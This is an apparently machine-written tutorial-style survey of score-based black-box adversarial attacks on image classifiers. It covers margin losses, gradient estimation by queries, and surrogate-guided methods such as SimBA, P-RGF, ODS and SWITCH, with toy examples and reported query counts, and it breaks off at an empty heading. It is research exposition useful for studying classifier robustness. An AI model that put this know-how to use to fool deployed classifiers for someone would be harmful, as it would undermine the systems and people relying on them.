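# Simple surrogate-gradient and ensemble-weight search in score-based black-box attacks

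## The setting: attacking a classifier through its scores

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a number, called a class score, for each possible class, such as "cat" or "dog". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the prediction wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

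Anyone who has a network's parameters can use the gradient of its scores to find adversarial examples, because the gradient shows which way to change each pixel. In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker sees only the scores returned for each image submitted. But the attacker may have other classifiers trained for a similar task and can compute their gradients. These gradients are useful because an image that fools one network often fools another. Two simple methods from 2022 combine them with the target network's scores. One tries the gradients of the available models one at a time and keeps any step that helps. The other attacks several models at once and searches for how much weight to give each. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, reported that the one-at-a-time search typically needed fewer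 queries than much more elaborate methods.

The target model is the model under attack, which many papers call the "victim". A surrogate model is one that the attacker owns and can differentiate. A query is one image sent to the target model, together with the scores that come back. Work done on surrogates uses no queries. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the target model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict one particular wrong class, called the target class.

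A norm bound limits how much the attacker may alter the image. The perturbation δ is the list of changes to all the pixel values. Its l2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so D = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates. Lord and colleagues allow an l2 length of √(0.001·D), which for this image is about 12.3 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is a change of about 8 per value on the usual scale of 0 to 255, but the attacker may also concentrate it in one corner of the image. An l-infinity bound of 16/255, common in work on transfer, allows every value to change by up to 16 on the same scale. The success rate under one bound is therefore a poor guide to the rate under the other.

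### The margin loss and the ascent step

The attacker needs a single number that tells how close the target model is to a mistake. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the target model returns 3.0 for cat, 2.4 for dog and 0.5 for fox. The margin loss for an untargeted attack is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class y:

$$L(x) = \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x) - f_y(x)$$

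In this example the loss is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6. The prediction is right while the loss is negative, and the attack succeeds once the loss passes zero. If the target class is fox, the attacker instead takes the fox score minus the highest of the other scores, 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5. This is further below zero, which suggests how much harder a targeted attack can be.

The sign of the difference is a convention and doesn't affect the search. Lord and colleagues subtract in the order given above and maximize the result, while *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of black-box attacks, reverses the order and minimizes it.

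It also makes little difference whether the target model returns raw scores (logits) or probabilities. Softmax, the standard conversion, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which turns 3.0, 2.4 and 0.5 into roughly 61%, 34% and 5%. Taking logarithms recovers the differences between the scores. The log of 34% minus the log of 61% is −0.6, up to rounding, the same as 2.4 − 3.0. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), one of the first score-based attacks, also used log-probabilities because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the logarithm keeps changes in the other probabilities visible.

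With the gradient in hand, raising the loss is routine. The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also used to produce training examples for sturdier networks (adversarial training). One step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\,(x_t + \eta\, g_t)$$

where η is the step size and g is the direction. Under an l2 bound, g is the gradient of the loss divided by its own length. Under an l-infinity bound it is the sign of the gradient, +1 or −1 in each coordinate. The projection Π pulls the result back to the nearest permitted image if the step has overshot the bound.

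In a small example, the image has two pixel values and the scores respond linearly. Per unit of the first value, the cat score changes by −1, dog by +2 and fox by +1. Per unit of the second, they change by −2, +2 and −1. The gradient of the margin loss is dog's slopes minus cat's, which is (3, 4) and has length 5. An l2 step of 0.1 adds (0.06, 0.08) to the image and raises the loss from −0.6 to −0.1. A second step would bring the perturbation to length 0.2. If the bound is 0.15, the projection shortens it to (0.09, 0.12), where cat scores 2.67 and dog 2.82. The loss is then +0.15 and the prediction is dog. Under an l-infinity bound of 0.1, a single sign step moves both values by 0.1, which raises the loss to +0.1 and also changes the prediction to dog. No perturbation of length 0.15 can change the prediction to fox, because it can raise the targeted loss by at most 0.34 from its starting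 value of −2.5.

### What a gradient costs in queries

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows the slopes. A score-based attacker can instead measure them by finite differences. The attacker computes the loss with one coordinate raised by a small amount σ and again with that coordinate lowered by σ, then divides the difference by 2σ.

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + \sigma e_i) - L(x - \sigma e_i)}{2\sigma}$$

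Here e_i is the vector with 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. In the toy image, with σ = 0.01, the two queries for the first coordinate return losses of −0.57 and −0.63. Dividing their difference, 0.06, by 2σ = 0.02 gives the correct slope of 3. Two more queries give the other slope.

The 224 by 224 image has 150,528 coordinates, so at two queries per coordinate, estimating the gradient for a single step takes 301,056 queries. Chen and colleagues did the same calculation for Inception-v3, which takes 299 by 299 images, and got 536,406 queries. They put a query at tens of milliseconds on one graphics processor. Even at ten milliseconds, one such gradient would take about an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. One-sided differences, which reuse the loss at the current image, only halve the number of queries. Whatever the formula, each query gives one new number about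 the loss, so an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand cannot recover all 150,528 slopes with fewer queries than one-sided differences use.

Attackers can, however, settle for less than all of it. Chen and colleagues updated one coordinate at a time (in practice, small batches), so that every pair of queries led to some movement. A second way is to average over a modest number q of random directions u_i, weighting each by how much the loss changes along it:

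$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x)}{\sigma}\, u_i$$

An attacker can also try a step and keep it if the loss improves, without estimating the gradient, as the 2019 SimBA attack does. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) still divides the field into gradient estimation and random search.

High dimension makes both routes inefficient. A short step raises the loss in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient. For a random direction in D dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/D. With D = 150,528, a typical cosine is therefore about 1/388, so a random step gains about 1/388 of what a gradient step of the same length would gain. Queries alone do work, because the attacker always finds out whether a step helped and errors don't accumulate unnoticed, but the attack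 needs many of them. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) mentions tens of thousands of queries for one image, which may take too long, cost too much money, or alert whoever runs the target model.

### What a surrogate gives for nothing

The opposite strategy sends no queries while it builds the image. The attacker runs projected gradient ascent on a surrogate, where exact gradients can be computed without querying the target, and then submits the finished image to the target model in the hope that it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this possibility from the start. On handwritten digits, images made to fool one of their classifiers caused error rates from 2% to 87% on another.

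Transfer success rates have risen over ten years of work, but they still vary widely. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Untargeted examples optimised on one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of images, at fairly large perturbations. Targeted examples produced the target class on a second network only 0% to 4% of the time. When Liu and colleagues optimised targeted examples on four networks at once, the fifth predicted the target class on 11% to 46% of images. These perturbations were also somewhat larger, but enlarging the perturbations had not made the targeted attack effective when it used a single surrogate.

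*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, shows that transfer depends heavily on the method and the pair of models. Its adversarial examples were made on the network ResNet-50 with an l-infinity bound of 16/255. Plain iterated sign steps fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled VGG-16, an older network of a related type, on 36.5%, and ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture, on 7.5%. The best untargeted method, OPS, which computes its gradients through many random transformations and perturbations, reached 90.6% to 98.8% on the other ordinarily trained networks. Untargeted transfer can therefore be strong today, at least at this generous bound. When the attack had to produce a chosen class, OPS fell to between 13.0% and 34.3% on those networks, and the strongest targeted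 method, L2T, ranged from 41.5% to 93.6%.

The deeper weakness of pure transfer is that the attacker cannot tell when the attack is failing. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* that the surrogate's gradient may point into a region where the target model is still correct, and that a transfer attack has no procedure for adjusting. In the earlier two-pixel image, suppose the surrogate's gradient points along (1, −1). A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the surrogate's loss, so the attacker, who sees only the surrogate, continues. Meanwhile, the target model's loss has fallen from −0.6 to −0.67. One query would have revealed this drop, and a second, with the step reversed, would have shown the loss rising to −0.53.

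The main reason to combine the two strategies is that a surrogate can propose a direction without querying the target, and one or two queries then show whether that direction is useful. Even a surrogate gradient that is poorly aligned with the target's can help. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly orthogonal to one another, with cosines close to zero. But a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.0026, so a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 would be about nineteen times better. The prior-guided estimators of 2019 and 2020 use this advantage by biasing their random directions towards a surrogate's gradient.

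Whether real attackers often have both scores and good surrogates is disputed, and Lord and colleagues take no side. They are interested in how similar separately trained networks must be for such attacks to work at all.

### Counting successes and queries

A typical experiment attacks about a thousand images that the target model classifies correctly. Each image gets its own attack, which runs until it succeeds or reaches a query limit, often 10,000. The success rate is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within both the norm bound and the query limit. Researchers also report the mean or median number of queries per image, or both.

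These two averages can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. For example, an attack that needs 6 queries on 90 images out of 100 and 4,000 on each of the other ten has a median of 6 and a mean of about 405. A steadier attack that needs 60 queries on every image has a median and a mean of 60. The first attack is ten times better by the median but nearly seven times worse by the mean. It is the better choice for fooling the model on any one picture, but someone paying by the query to get through all 100 should choose the second, which needs 6,000 queries in total instead of 40,540.

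Skewed query counts like these are normal for surrogate-based attacks. An attack needs only a handful of queries when the surrogate's gradient transfers, but is closer to blind search when it doesn't. Zheng and colleagues also find that images far from the target model's decision boundary take more queries whatever the method. Lord and colleagues don't report means because a few difficult images can dominate them. However, a median doesn't show how many queries the hardest images need. The full curve of successes against queries, which they also plot, is more informative than either number.

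The query limit and the treatment of failures also affect reported query counts. With the limit cut to 1,000 queries, the first attack in the example succeeds on 90% of images. If the mean is then taken over successes only, as Cheng and colleagues do, it drops from 405 to 6 even though the attack is the same, because the ten hard images are no longer counted. A mean over successes is meaningless without the success rate, and two such means can be compared fairly only when the success rates are close. A median over all images, including failures, is harder to make misleadingly low. Lord and colleagues list the median for one stripped-down attack as "failure" because it succeeded on only 38% of images.

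## 2019 to 2020: plain random search and prior-guided estimators

In 2019 a very simple random search reduced the number of queries a score-based attack typically needed to below a thousand per image, without any surrogate. Over the next two years, several groups added surrogates to random search and to gradient estimation. Researchers then used these methods as the standard baselines for the simpler attacks of 2022.

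### SimBA: one direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents a random search called SimBA, short for "Simple Black-box Attack", as a loop of fewer than twenty lines of code. The attacker fixes an orthonormal basis, a set of directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. In each round, the attacker picks an unused direction q at random and queries the image moved by a small step ε along q. If the loss improves, the attacker keeps the step. If not, the attacker queries the image moved by ε the other way and keeps that step if it helps. If neither step helps, the attacker goes on to the next direction. A round takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, because the first try often works.

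In the two-pixel image used earlier, the margin loss starts at −0.6 and has slopes of 3 and 4. A step of 0.1 in the first value raises the loss to −0.3, and a step of 0.1 in the second raises it to +0.1, so the prediction changes after two rounds. The perturbation is then (0.1, 0.1), with length √2 × 0.1. T accepted steps give a length of exactly √T·ε, because steps at right angles cannot cancel or reinforce one another. With Guo and colleagues' step size of 0.2, an attacker could accept about 3,760 steps before reaching the l2 bound of 12.3 for a 224 by 224 image. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps within the same bound, which together raise the loss about twice as far but require four times as many queries.

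Guo and colleagues tested two bases. In the pixel basis, each direction is one colour value of one pixel, so a step of 0.2 changes that value by 51 on a scale of 0 to 255. The other basis uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. The attacker starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies, whose patterns vary slowly across the image, and adds higher ones only once those run out. If the target model were perfectly linear, either adding or subtracting the step would always help. On a ResNet-50 network, at least one of the two lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of the low-frequency directions but only 73% of the pixel directions.

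The median untargeted attack took 944 queries in the pixel basis and 582 in the low-frequency basis. For targeted attacks, the medians were 7,038 and 4,854. But after 60,000 queries, the low-frequency search still had no targeted adversarial example for about 2.5% of images, apparently because they need fine detail that low frequencies cannot supply. The pixel search eventually succeeded on all of them.

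Both bases are the same for every image and target model, so everything specific to the image being attacked has to come from queries, except what a surrogate can supply beforehand.

### Random gradient-free estimation with a surrogate prior

SimBA records only whether a step helped. Random gradient-free estimation, or RGF, also uses the size of each change. It is the averaging formula from the previous section, with random directions u_i of length 1. As the test step σ shrinks, the estimate approaches

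$$\hat g \approx \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} (u_i^\top \nabla L)\, u_i$$

The estimate weights each direction by the slope of the loss along it, so the components along the true gradient add up while the sideways components partly cancel. Cheng and colleagues' error formula gives a squared cosine of about q/(D + q − 1) between the estimate and the gradient. With q = 50 directions and D = 150,528 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.018. This is about seven times the cosine for a single random direction, but each attack step takes 51 queries.

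P-RGF, the prior-guided version that Cheng and colleagues proposed, tilts the random directions towards a surrogate gradient v, scaled to length 1:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\; v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\;\, \overline{(I - vv^\top)\,\xi_i}$$

Here ξ_i is a fresh random direction, the matrix I − vv^⊤ removes its component along v, and the bar denotes rescaling the remainder to length 1. The coefficient λ controls how closely each u_i aligns with v. At λ = 1/D the sampling is the same as in plain RGF, and at λ = 1 every direction is the surrogate gradient itself. The attacker then measures slopes along the u_i and averages as before. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2018) had already stretched a random search along surrogate gradients for general optimisation, but did not apply it to adversarial attacks.

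How much tilt is best depends on the cosine α between the surrogate gradient and the target's true gradient. (If α is negative, the attacker reverses v.) Cheng and colleagues choose the λ that minimises the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the estimate, after the best possible rescaling:

$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{D+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2 Dq-\alpha^4 D(D+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{D+2q-2} \end{cases}$$

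The thresholds are low. With D = 150,528 and q = 50, the upper one is α ≈ 0.026. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 is well above it, so λ is 1 and the attacker uses the surrogate gradient as the estimate without sampling any random directions. Mixing helps only in the narrow band below that threshold. At α = 0.015, for example, λ should be about 0.015, and the mixed estimate reaches a cosine of about 0.020, compared with 0.015 for the surrogate gradient alone and 0.018 for fifty purely random directions.

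The attacker doesn't know α and has to measure it. One query at x + σv gives the slope along v, which is α times the length of the true gradient. To find that length, the attacker measures the slopes along S random directions w_s and uses the fact that a squared slope averages 1/D of the squared length:

$$\|\nabla L\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\frac{L(x+\sigma w_s)-L(x)}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

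Cheng and colleagues use S = 10 and repeat the measurement only every ten steps of the attack, because the length changes slowly. With ten directions, the estimate is typically off by about a fifth, which is accurate enough to tell a useful surrogate gradient from a useless one.

In untargeted tests with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, plain RGF took a mean of 1,309 queries against Inception-v3 and P-RGF took 745, at success rates of 97.7% and 98.1%. Against ResNet-50, the mean fell from 673 to 265. Setting λ from the measured α mattered a great deal, since with λ fixed at 0.05 or 0.5, P-RGF's mean against Inception-v3 was still above 1,000. A simpler change also helped, which was to draw the random directions at a resolution of 50 by 50 and enlarge them, favouring slow variation much as SimBA's low-frequency basis does. This reduced the mean against Inception-v3 to 910 for RGF and 649 for P-RGF.

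Cheng and colleagues also tracked the cosine similarity between the surrogate and true gradients during the attack. It was highest at the start and then fell, and λ fell with it. Because the surrogate gradient became less useful as the attack moved away from the original image, they concluded that λ has to adapt at every stage.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adapts prior-guided estimators to attacks that see only the predicted label. Its Prior-OPT method handles surrogate gradients separately from random directions because the surrogate gradients' cosines with the true gradient vary much more and need more precise measurement. In the example with α = 0.015, an ideal separate treatment would give a cosine of nearly 0.024 instead of 0.020.

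### ODS and the coimage

P-RGF takes one direction from the surrogate, the gradient of the attack loss, and fills in the rest with noise from the whole pixel space. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, get every direction from the surrogate. Their method, output diversified sampling (ODS), draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and follows the gradient of the weighted sum of the surrogate's class scores:

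$$d_{\text{ODS}}(x, s, w) = \frac{\nabla_x\left(w^\top s(x)\right)}{\left\|\nabla_x\left(w^\top s(x)\right)\right\|_2}, \qquad w \sim U(-1,1)^C$$

Here s(x) is the list of C class scores that the surrogate returns for image x. Each new draw of w gives a new direction and requires one gradient computation on the surrogate. The gradient of the margin loss is a special case, with weight +1 on the rival class, −1 on the correct class and 0 on all others.

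Tashiro and colleagues observed that random pixel noise hardly changes a network's scores, so many random tries have nearly the same effect. They measured the mean distance between a ResNet-50 target's outputs after different perturbations, which was 0.79 with ODS directions from a VGG-19 surrogate and 0.07 with Gaussian noise.

The coimage, a term that Lord and colleagues later brought to this setting, explains the difference. Near a given image, the surrogate's scores respond almost linearly to small changes. Each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes has a gradient of 150,528 numbers, and stacking these gradients as rows gives a matrix, the Jacobian. The coimage is the set of all weighted sums of these rows. Any small change to the image splits into a part in the coimage and a part at right angles to every row, and to a first approximation only the part in the coimage affects the scores. A thousand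 rows can span at most 1,000 dimensions, so at least 149,528 of the 150,528 dimensions have no effect on the scores, to the same approximation. Every ODS direction is a weighted sum of the rows, so it lies in the coimage.

If the attacker knew the target model's own coimage, searching only there would lose nothing, because the gradient of any loss computed from the scores lies inside it. The attacker has the surrogate's coimage instead, which contains only part of the target's gradient. Let ρ be the cosine between the target's gradient and the nearest direction in the surrogate's coimage. A direction drawn evenly from those 1,000 dimensions then has a typical cosine of ρ/√1000 with the gradient, compared with 1/√150,528 for a direction drawn from all of pixel space. The smaller space is better as soon as ρ exceeds 0.08. At ρ = 0.5 a typical draw is six times better. (ODS doesn't draw evenly.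 It favours directions to which the scores respond strongly.)

A thousand dimensions picked at random would also have a ρ of about 0.08, so a smaller space helps only if the surrogate has learned something that the target has also learned. Tashiro and colleagues saw this in practice when surrogates with random weights failed to produce diverse outputs on the target. Surrogates trained on different classes from the target did help. In a label-only attack, which shrinks a perturbation that already fools the target, random directions reduced the median l2 length to 4.30 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.98 for ODS directions from networks trained on 100 other ImageNet classes and 0.57 for those from ordinary ImageNet networks.

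Adding ODS to SimBA requires changing two lines. Each round, the attacker picks a surrogate at random, draws w, computes the ODS direction at the current image and tries a step each way along it. These directions are no longer orthogonal, so the √T·ε rule for the perturbation's length does not hold. Tashiro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 300 images with four surrogates. Untargeted attacks took a mean of 242 queries, compared with 909 for SimBA with the low-frequency basis, and the median perturbation was half as long. Targeted attacks took 3,503 queries instead of 7,114.

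ODS is just as easy to use in random gradient-free estimation. The attacker replaces the random u_i in the averaging formula with ODS directions, measures the slope along each and averages, without having to set λ or measure α. Tashiro and colleagues tested this combination, ODS-RGF, with one surrogate, ResNet-34, and an l2 bound. Untargeted attacks took a mean of 633 queries with plain RGF, 211 with P-RGF and 133 with ODS-RGF. For targeted attacks the means were 3,141, 2,296 and 1,043. The improvement over P-RGF was larger for targeted attacks, probably because they have further to go and need good directions long after the first surrogate gradient has stopped helping. However, when Lord and colleagues reran the untargeted comparison in 2022, they found that most of the gap came from the methods' different default settings.

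The advantage also depended on the norm. Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches and uses no surrogate, took a mean of 60 queries for untargeted attacks under an l-infinity bound of 0.05, while ODS-RGF took 78 even with four surrogates. Under an l2 bound of 5, ODS-RGF took 144 queries and Square Attack took 647.

### Training on the way: SimBA++, LeBA and TREMBA

The methods described so far use surrogates without retraining them. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) develops its attack in three stages, the last of which retrains the surrogate. The first stage, SimBA+, modifies SimBA in the pixel basis. The attacker draws a pixel coordinate with probability proportional to the size of the surrogate gradient there and blurs the change over its neighbours. The attacker ignores the gradient's sign and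 still uses queries to decide whether to raise or lower the value. The second stage, SimBA++, adds a transfer attack every twenty rounds. The attacker runs ten gradient steps on the surrogate, with momentum and smoothing, sends the result as a single query and keeps it if the loss improves. Neither stage involves any training. Against Inception-v3, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SimBA took a mean of 874.5 queries, SimBA+ 725.2 and SimBA++ 295.7. About three quarters of the total reduction came from adding the transfer step, even though the same transfer attack on its own fooled only 44% to 69% of images across five target models.

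LeBA, short for "Learnable Black-Box Attack", also retrains the surrogate during the attack. Each query shows how much a known small change Δ altered the target's log-probability for the correct class, from log P to log P′. A surrogate with the right gradient would predict that difference. After every 24 stored results, the attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce

$$\left(g_s^\top \Delta - \gamma\,(\log P' - \log P)\right)^2$$

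averaged over the stored results, where g_s is the gradient of the surrogate's own log-probability and γ corrects for the two models' different scales. A second term, with a weight of only 0.01, pulls the surrogate's probabilities towards the target's. The training data are a by-product of the attack and need no extra queries. The price is computation, because the attacker must differentiate a gradient, and a surrogate that changes from image to image. Against Inception-v3, the retraining lowered the mean from 295.7 to 243.8 queries, and against ResNet-50 only from 187.3 to 178.7. With VGG-16 as the surrogate it saved no queries at all, though the success rate rose slightly. The benefit did carry over to new pictures. On another thousand images, the retrained weights cut the mean against Inception-v3 from 183.0 to 151.3 without further training. But Square Attack, with no surrogate, slightly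 beat LeBA on VGG-16, at 142.3 queries to 145.5.

TREMBA, from Huang and Zhang's *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019), requires far more training, all of it before the attack. An encoder network compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, and a decoder turns z into a perturbation within an l-infinity bound. Huang and Zhang train the pair to produce perturbations that fool four surrogates. To attack a new target model, they encode the image and then search over z alone. They query the target with small random variations of z and move z according to the resulting losses, much as in random gradient-free estimation. For ImageNet, z has 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 numbers, about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. Training took 500 passes over 49,000 images, and targeted attacks need a separate encoder-decoder pair for each target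 class, so covering all of ImageNet would require training a thousand pairs.

TREMBA's targeted attacks are very efficient. When the target class was tench, a kind of fish, TREMBA took a mean of 1,124 queries against DenseNet-121 and succeeded on 98.5% of images. P-RGF, started from a transferred image, took 7,263 and succeeded on 94.7%. (These means count each of a method's extra failures as 50,000 queries, the limit.) TREMBA's perturbations showed recognisable patterns such as fish scales. As with the coimage, what the 1,568 numbers encode matters more than how few there are. AutoZOOM, an earlier method, also searches a compressed space, but its network is trained only to reproduce images, not to fool a surrogate. It succeeded on 32.0% of images in the same test, and shrinking its latent vector to 512 numbers made its untargeted attacks worse.

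### Why few attacks followed the surrogate gradient

By late 2020 the common view was that surrogate gradients were useful but too unreliable to follow directly. Liu and colleagues had found the gradients of different ImageNet networks nearly orthogonal, and Yan, Guo and Zhang noted in *Subspace Attack* (2019) that if one surrogate's gradient lined up well with the target's, searching along it would be enough, but that this is "normally not the case". They therefore rotated among several surrogates and switched off random parts of each network to get more directions. In a test on small images, surrogate gradients recomputed at every step made a much better search space than gradients computed once at the original image.

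Others had found surrogates disappointing in practice. *Guessing Smart* (2018) describes a label-only attack that used a surrogate gradient to bias its sampling. The gradient had a "rather small effect", probably because the surrogate was weak, and a pure transfer attack from the same surrogate would have failed. Huang and Zhang trained a generator because they considered gradient information localised and sometimes misleading. Yang and colleagues attributed the failures of transfer-only attacks to local minima and alternated transfer with random search to escape them.

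These methods all limit their reliance on the surrogate gradient. P-RGF mixes it with noise unless its measured cosine similarity to the target model's gradient is high enough. SimBA+ does not use the gradient's sign, and SimBA++ follows the gradient in one round out of twenty. SimBA-ODS randomises the class weights, so the attacker practically never tries the gradient of the attack loss itself.

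Much of the evidence for caution, however, came from pure transfer attacks, which cannot correct a bad step. Such an attack can fail on half of all images even if most of its steps raise the target's loss. Near-orthogonality is also a weak objection, because by the formula of Cheng and colleagues, a cosine of 0.026 is enough to make the surrogate gradient a better guide than any mixture of it with fifty random directions.

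## 2020: following or reversing one surrogate's gradient

*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng et al., September 2020) introduces an attack called SWITCH. The attacker steps along the gradient of one surrogate and queries the target model only to check the result. If the loss has fallen, the attacker tries the opposite direction.

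P-RGF, which Cheng had also worked on, can return the surrogate gradient unmixed too, but only after using queries to measure how well it matches the target's gradient. SWITCH skips this measurement and tests the step directly with one query, and a good step needs no others.

### One iteration

The attacker already knows the target model's loss at the current image x from the previous iteration. The surrogate supplies a normalised gradient v at x, which gives two candidate images:

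$$x^{+} = \Pi(x + \eta v), \qquad x^{-} = \Pi(x - \eta v)$$

The attacker queries the first candidate and keeps it if the loss has not fallen. Otherwise, it queries the second candidate and moves to the one with the higher loss. The attacker then computes the surrogate's gradient at the new image.

An iteration therefore takes one or two queries. If v carried no information about the target model, the first step would lower the loss about half the time, so an iteration would average 1.5 queries. A better surrogate brings the average closer to 1.

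In the earlier two-pixel example, where the surrogate gradient points along (1, −1), the attacker keeps the reversed step, which raises the loss from −0.6 to −0.53. If both models are linear, every iteration does the same, and the prediction changes after nine iterations and 18 queries. Reversal makes the misleading direction usable but not efficient, since the perturbation is by then 0.9 long and a length of 0.12 along the true gradient would have been enough. With a norm bound of 0.15, this attack would never succeed, however many queries the attacker made.

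### Why reversing works, and when it fails

Ma and colleagues justify the reversal with a first-order Taylor expansion. Over a short step, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(x \pm \eta v) \approx L(x) \pm \eta\, v^\top \nabla L(x)$$

If one of the two steps lowers the loss, the other should raise it by the same amount, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything else about the gradient.

The argument fails when the step is too long or when v is nearly at right angles to the true gradient. The next term of the expansion shows how these two conditions combine. Let κ be the curvature of the loss along v. Both steps then change the loss by an extra κη²/2, whatever their direction. If κ is negative, both lower the loss when

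$$\eta > \frac{2\,|v^\top \nabla L(x)|}{|\kappa|}$$

The numerator shrinks as v approaches a right angle to the gradient, so a poorly aligned surrogate needs shorter steps. In the two-pixel example, the slope along v is about −0.71. If the curvature is −10, a reversed step of 0.1 still raises the loss by 0.02, but a step of 0.2 lowers it in both directions, by 0.34 forward and 0.06 in reverse.

A further problem with targeted attacks is that a step and its opposite can both lower the margin loss, even if the target model's scores are perfectly linear. Suppose the target class is fox, with a score of 1.0, while cat and dog are tied at 2.7. The targeted margin loss is −1.7. A step that raises cat by 0.1 and lowers dog by 0.1 takes the loss to −1.8, because cat now has the highest score. The opposite step gives dog the highest score and also takes the loss to −1.8. With linear scores and no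 projection, this cannot happen with the untargeted margin loss. That loss takes the maximum over the classes the attacker wants to promote, so if one direction lowers it, the other always raises it.

When both steps fail, plain SWITCH has no other direction to try. It takes the better of the two, so it may accept a step that lowers the loss, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. In the curved example, the attacker would accept the drop of 0.06. SimBA would leave the image unchanged and draw a new direction. If SWITCH left the image unchanged, the fixed surrogate would return the same gradient, and the attacker would repeat the two failed queries. Moving produces a new gradient, though several bad moves in a row can undo earlier progress.

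### A random fallback

The second version, SWITCH-RGF, replaces the forced move with random gradient-free estimation. When neither direction raises the loss, the attacker estimates the gradient from 50 random directions and steps along that estimate. In the next iteration, it goes back to the surrogate gradient.

An iteration that needs the fallback takes about 53 queries: two for the failed steps, 50 for the estimate and one for the loss at the new image. Even rare fallbacks can therefore account for most of the queries. If the first step works in 75% of iterations, the reversed step in 20% and neither in 5%, the average is 3.8 queries per iteration, and the fallback iterations use about 70% of all queries.

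Fifty random queries also give a more accurate gradient estimate on small images than on large ones. By the error formula of Cheng and colleagues, the estimate's typical cosine similarity with the true gradient is 0.127 on a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 coordinates, and 0.064 on a 64 by 64 colour image, which has 12,288.

A surrogate gradient can be less accurate than that and still gain more per query. On a 32 by 32 image, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 gains about 0.033 of a full gradient step per query, at 1.5 queries per iteration, while the random estimate gains about 0.0025. But for the same rise in loss, the surrogate's steps use about two and a half times as much perturbation length if they all point the same way. A generous norm bound leaves room for the extra length, but an attacker with a tight bound may reach the limit before the attack succeeds. The fallback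 uses more queries to raise the loss more per unit of length.

If the first two steps failed only because they were too long, trying a shorter step takes fewer queries than making a random estimate. In the curved example, halving the step from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the reversed surrogate gradient work again and takes two queries instead of 50. A random estimate makes more sense when the surrogate gradient is almost at right angles to the true one.

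### Results on small images

Ma and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on TinyImageNet, which contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. They ran untargeted and targeted attacks with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

Plain SWITCH used far fewer queries than the competing methods and reached what Ma and colleagues call a "satisfactory" success rate. SWITCH-RGF matched or exceeded its competitors' best success rates and still used fewer queries overall. Following the surrogate gradient was therefore enough for many images, but some of the attacks that failed could succeed with a second source of directions.

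Whether the fallback to random estimates is worth the extra queries depends on how one counts failures. Plain SWITCH has the lower mean over successful attacks alone, but Ma and colleagues also report means that count each failure as the full 10,000 queries. On that measure, one more success per hundred images lowers the mean by up to 100 queries, which can offset the queries used for many random estimates. The fallback mostly lowered this mean on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but raised it on TinyImageNet.

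The fallback also did worse than plain SWITCH against three defences that process the image before classifying it. JPEG compression and Feature Distillation discard fine detail by rounding the strengths of the image's wave patterns, while ComDefend uses neural networks to compress and rebuild the image. The fallback probably did worse because random gradient-free estimation relies on very small test steps, whose effects such processing can erase or scramble. The full-sized steps along the surrogate gradient are more likely to survive it.

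### The objection to searching the whole input space

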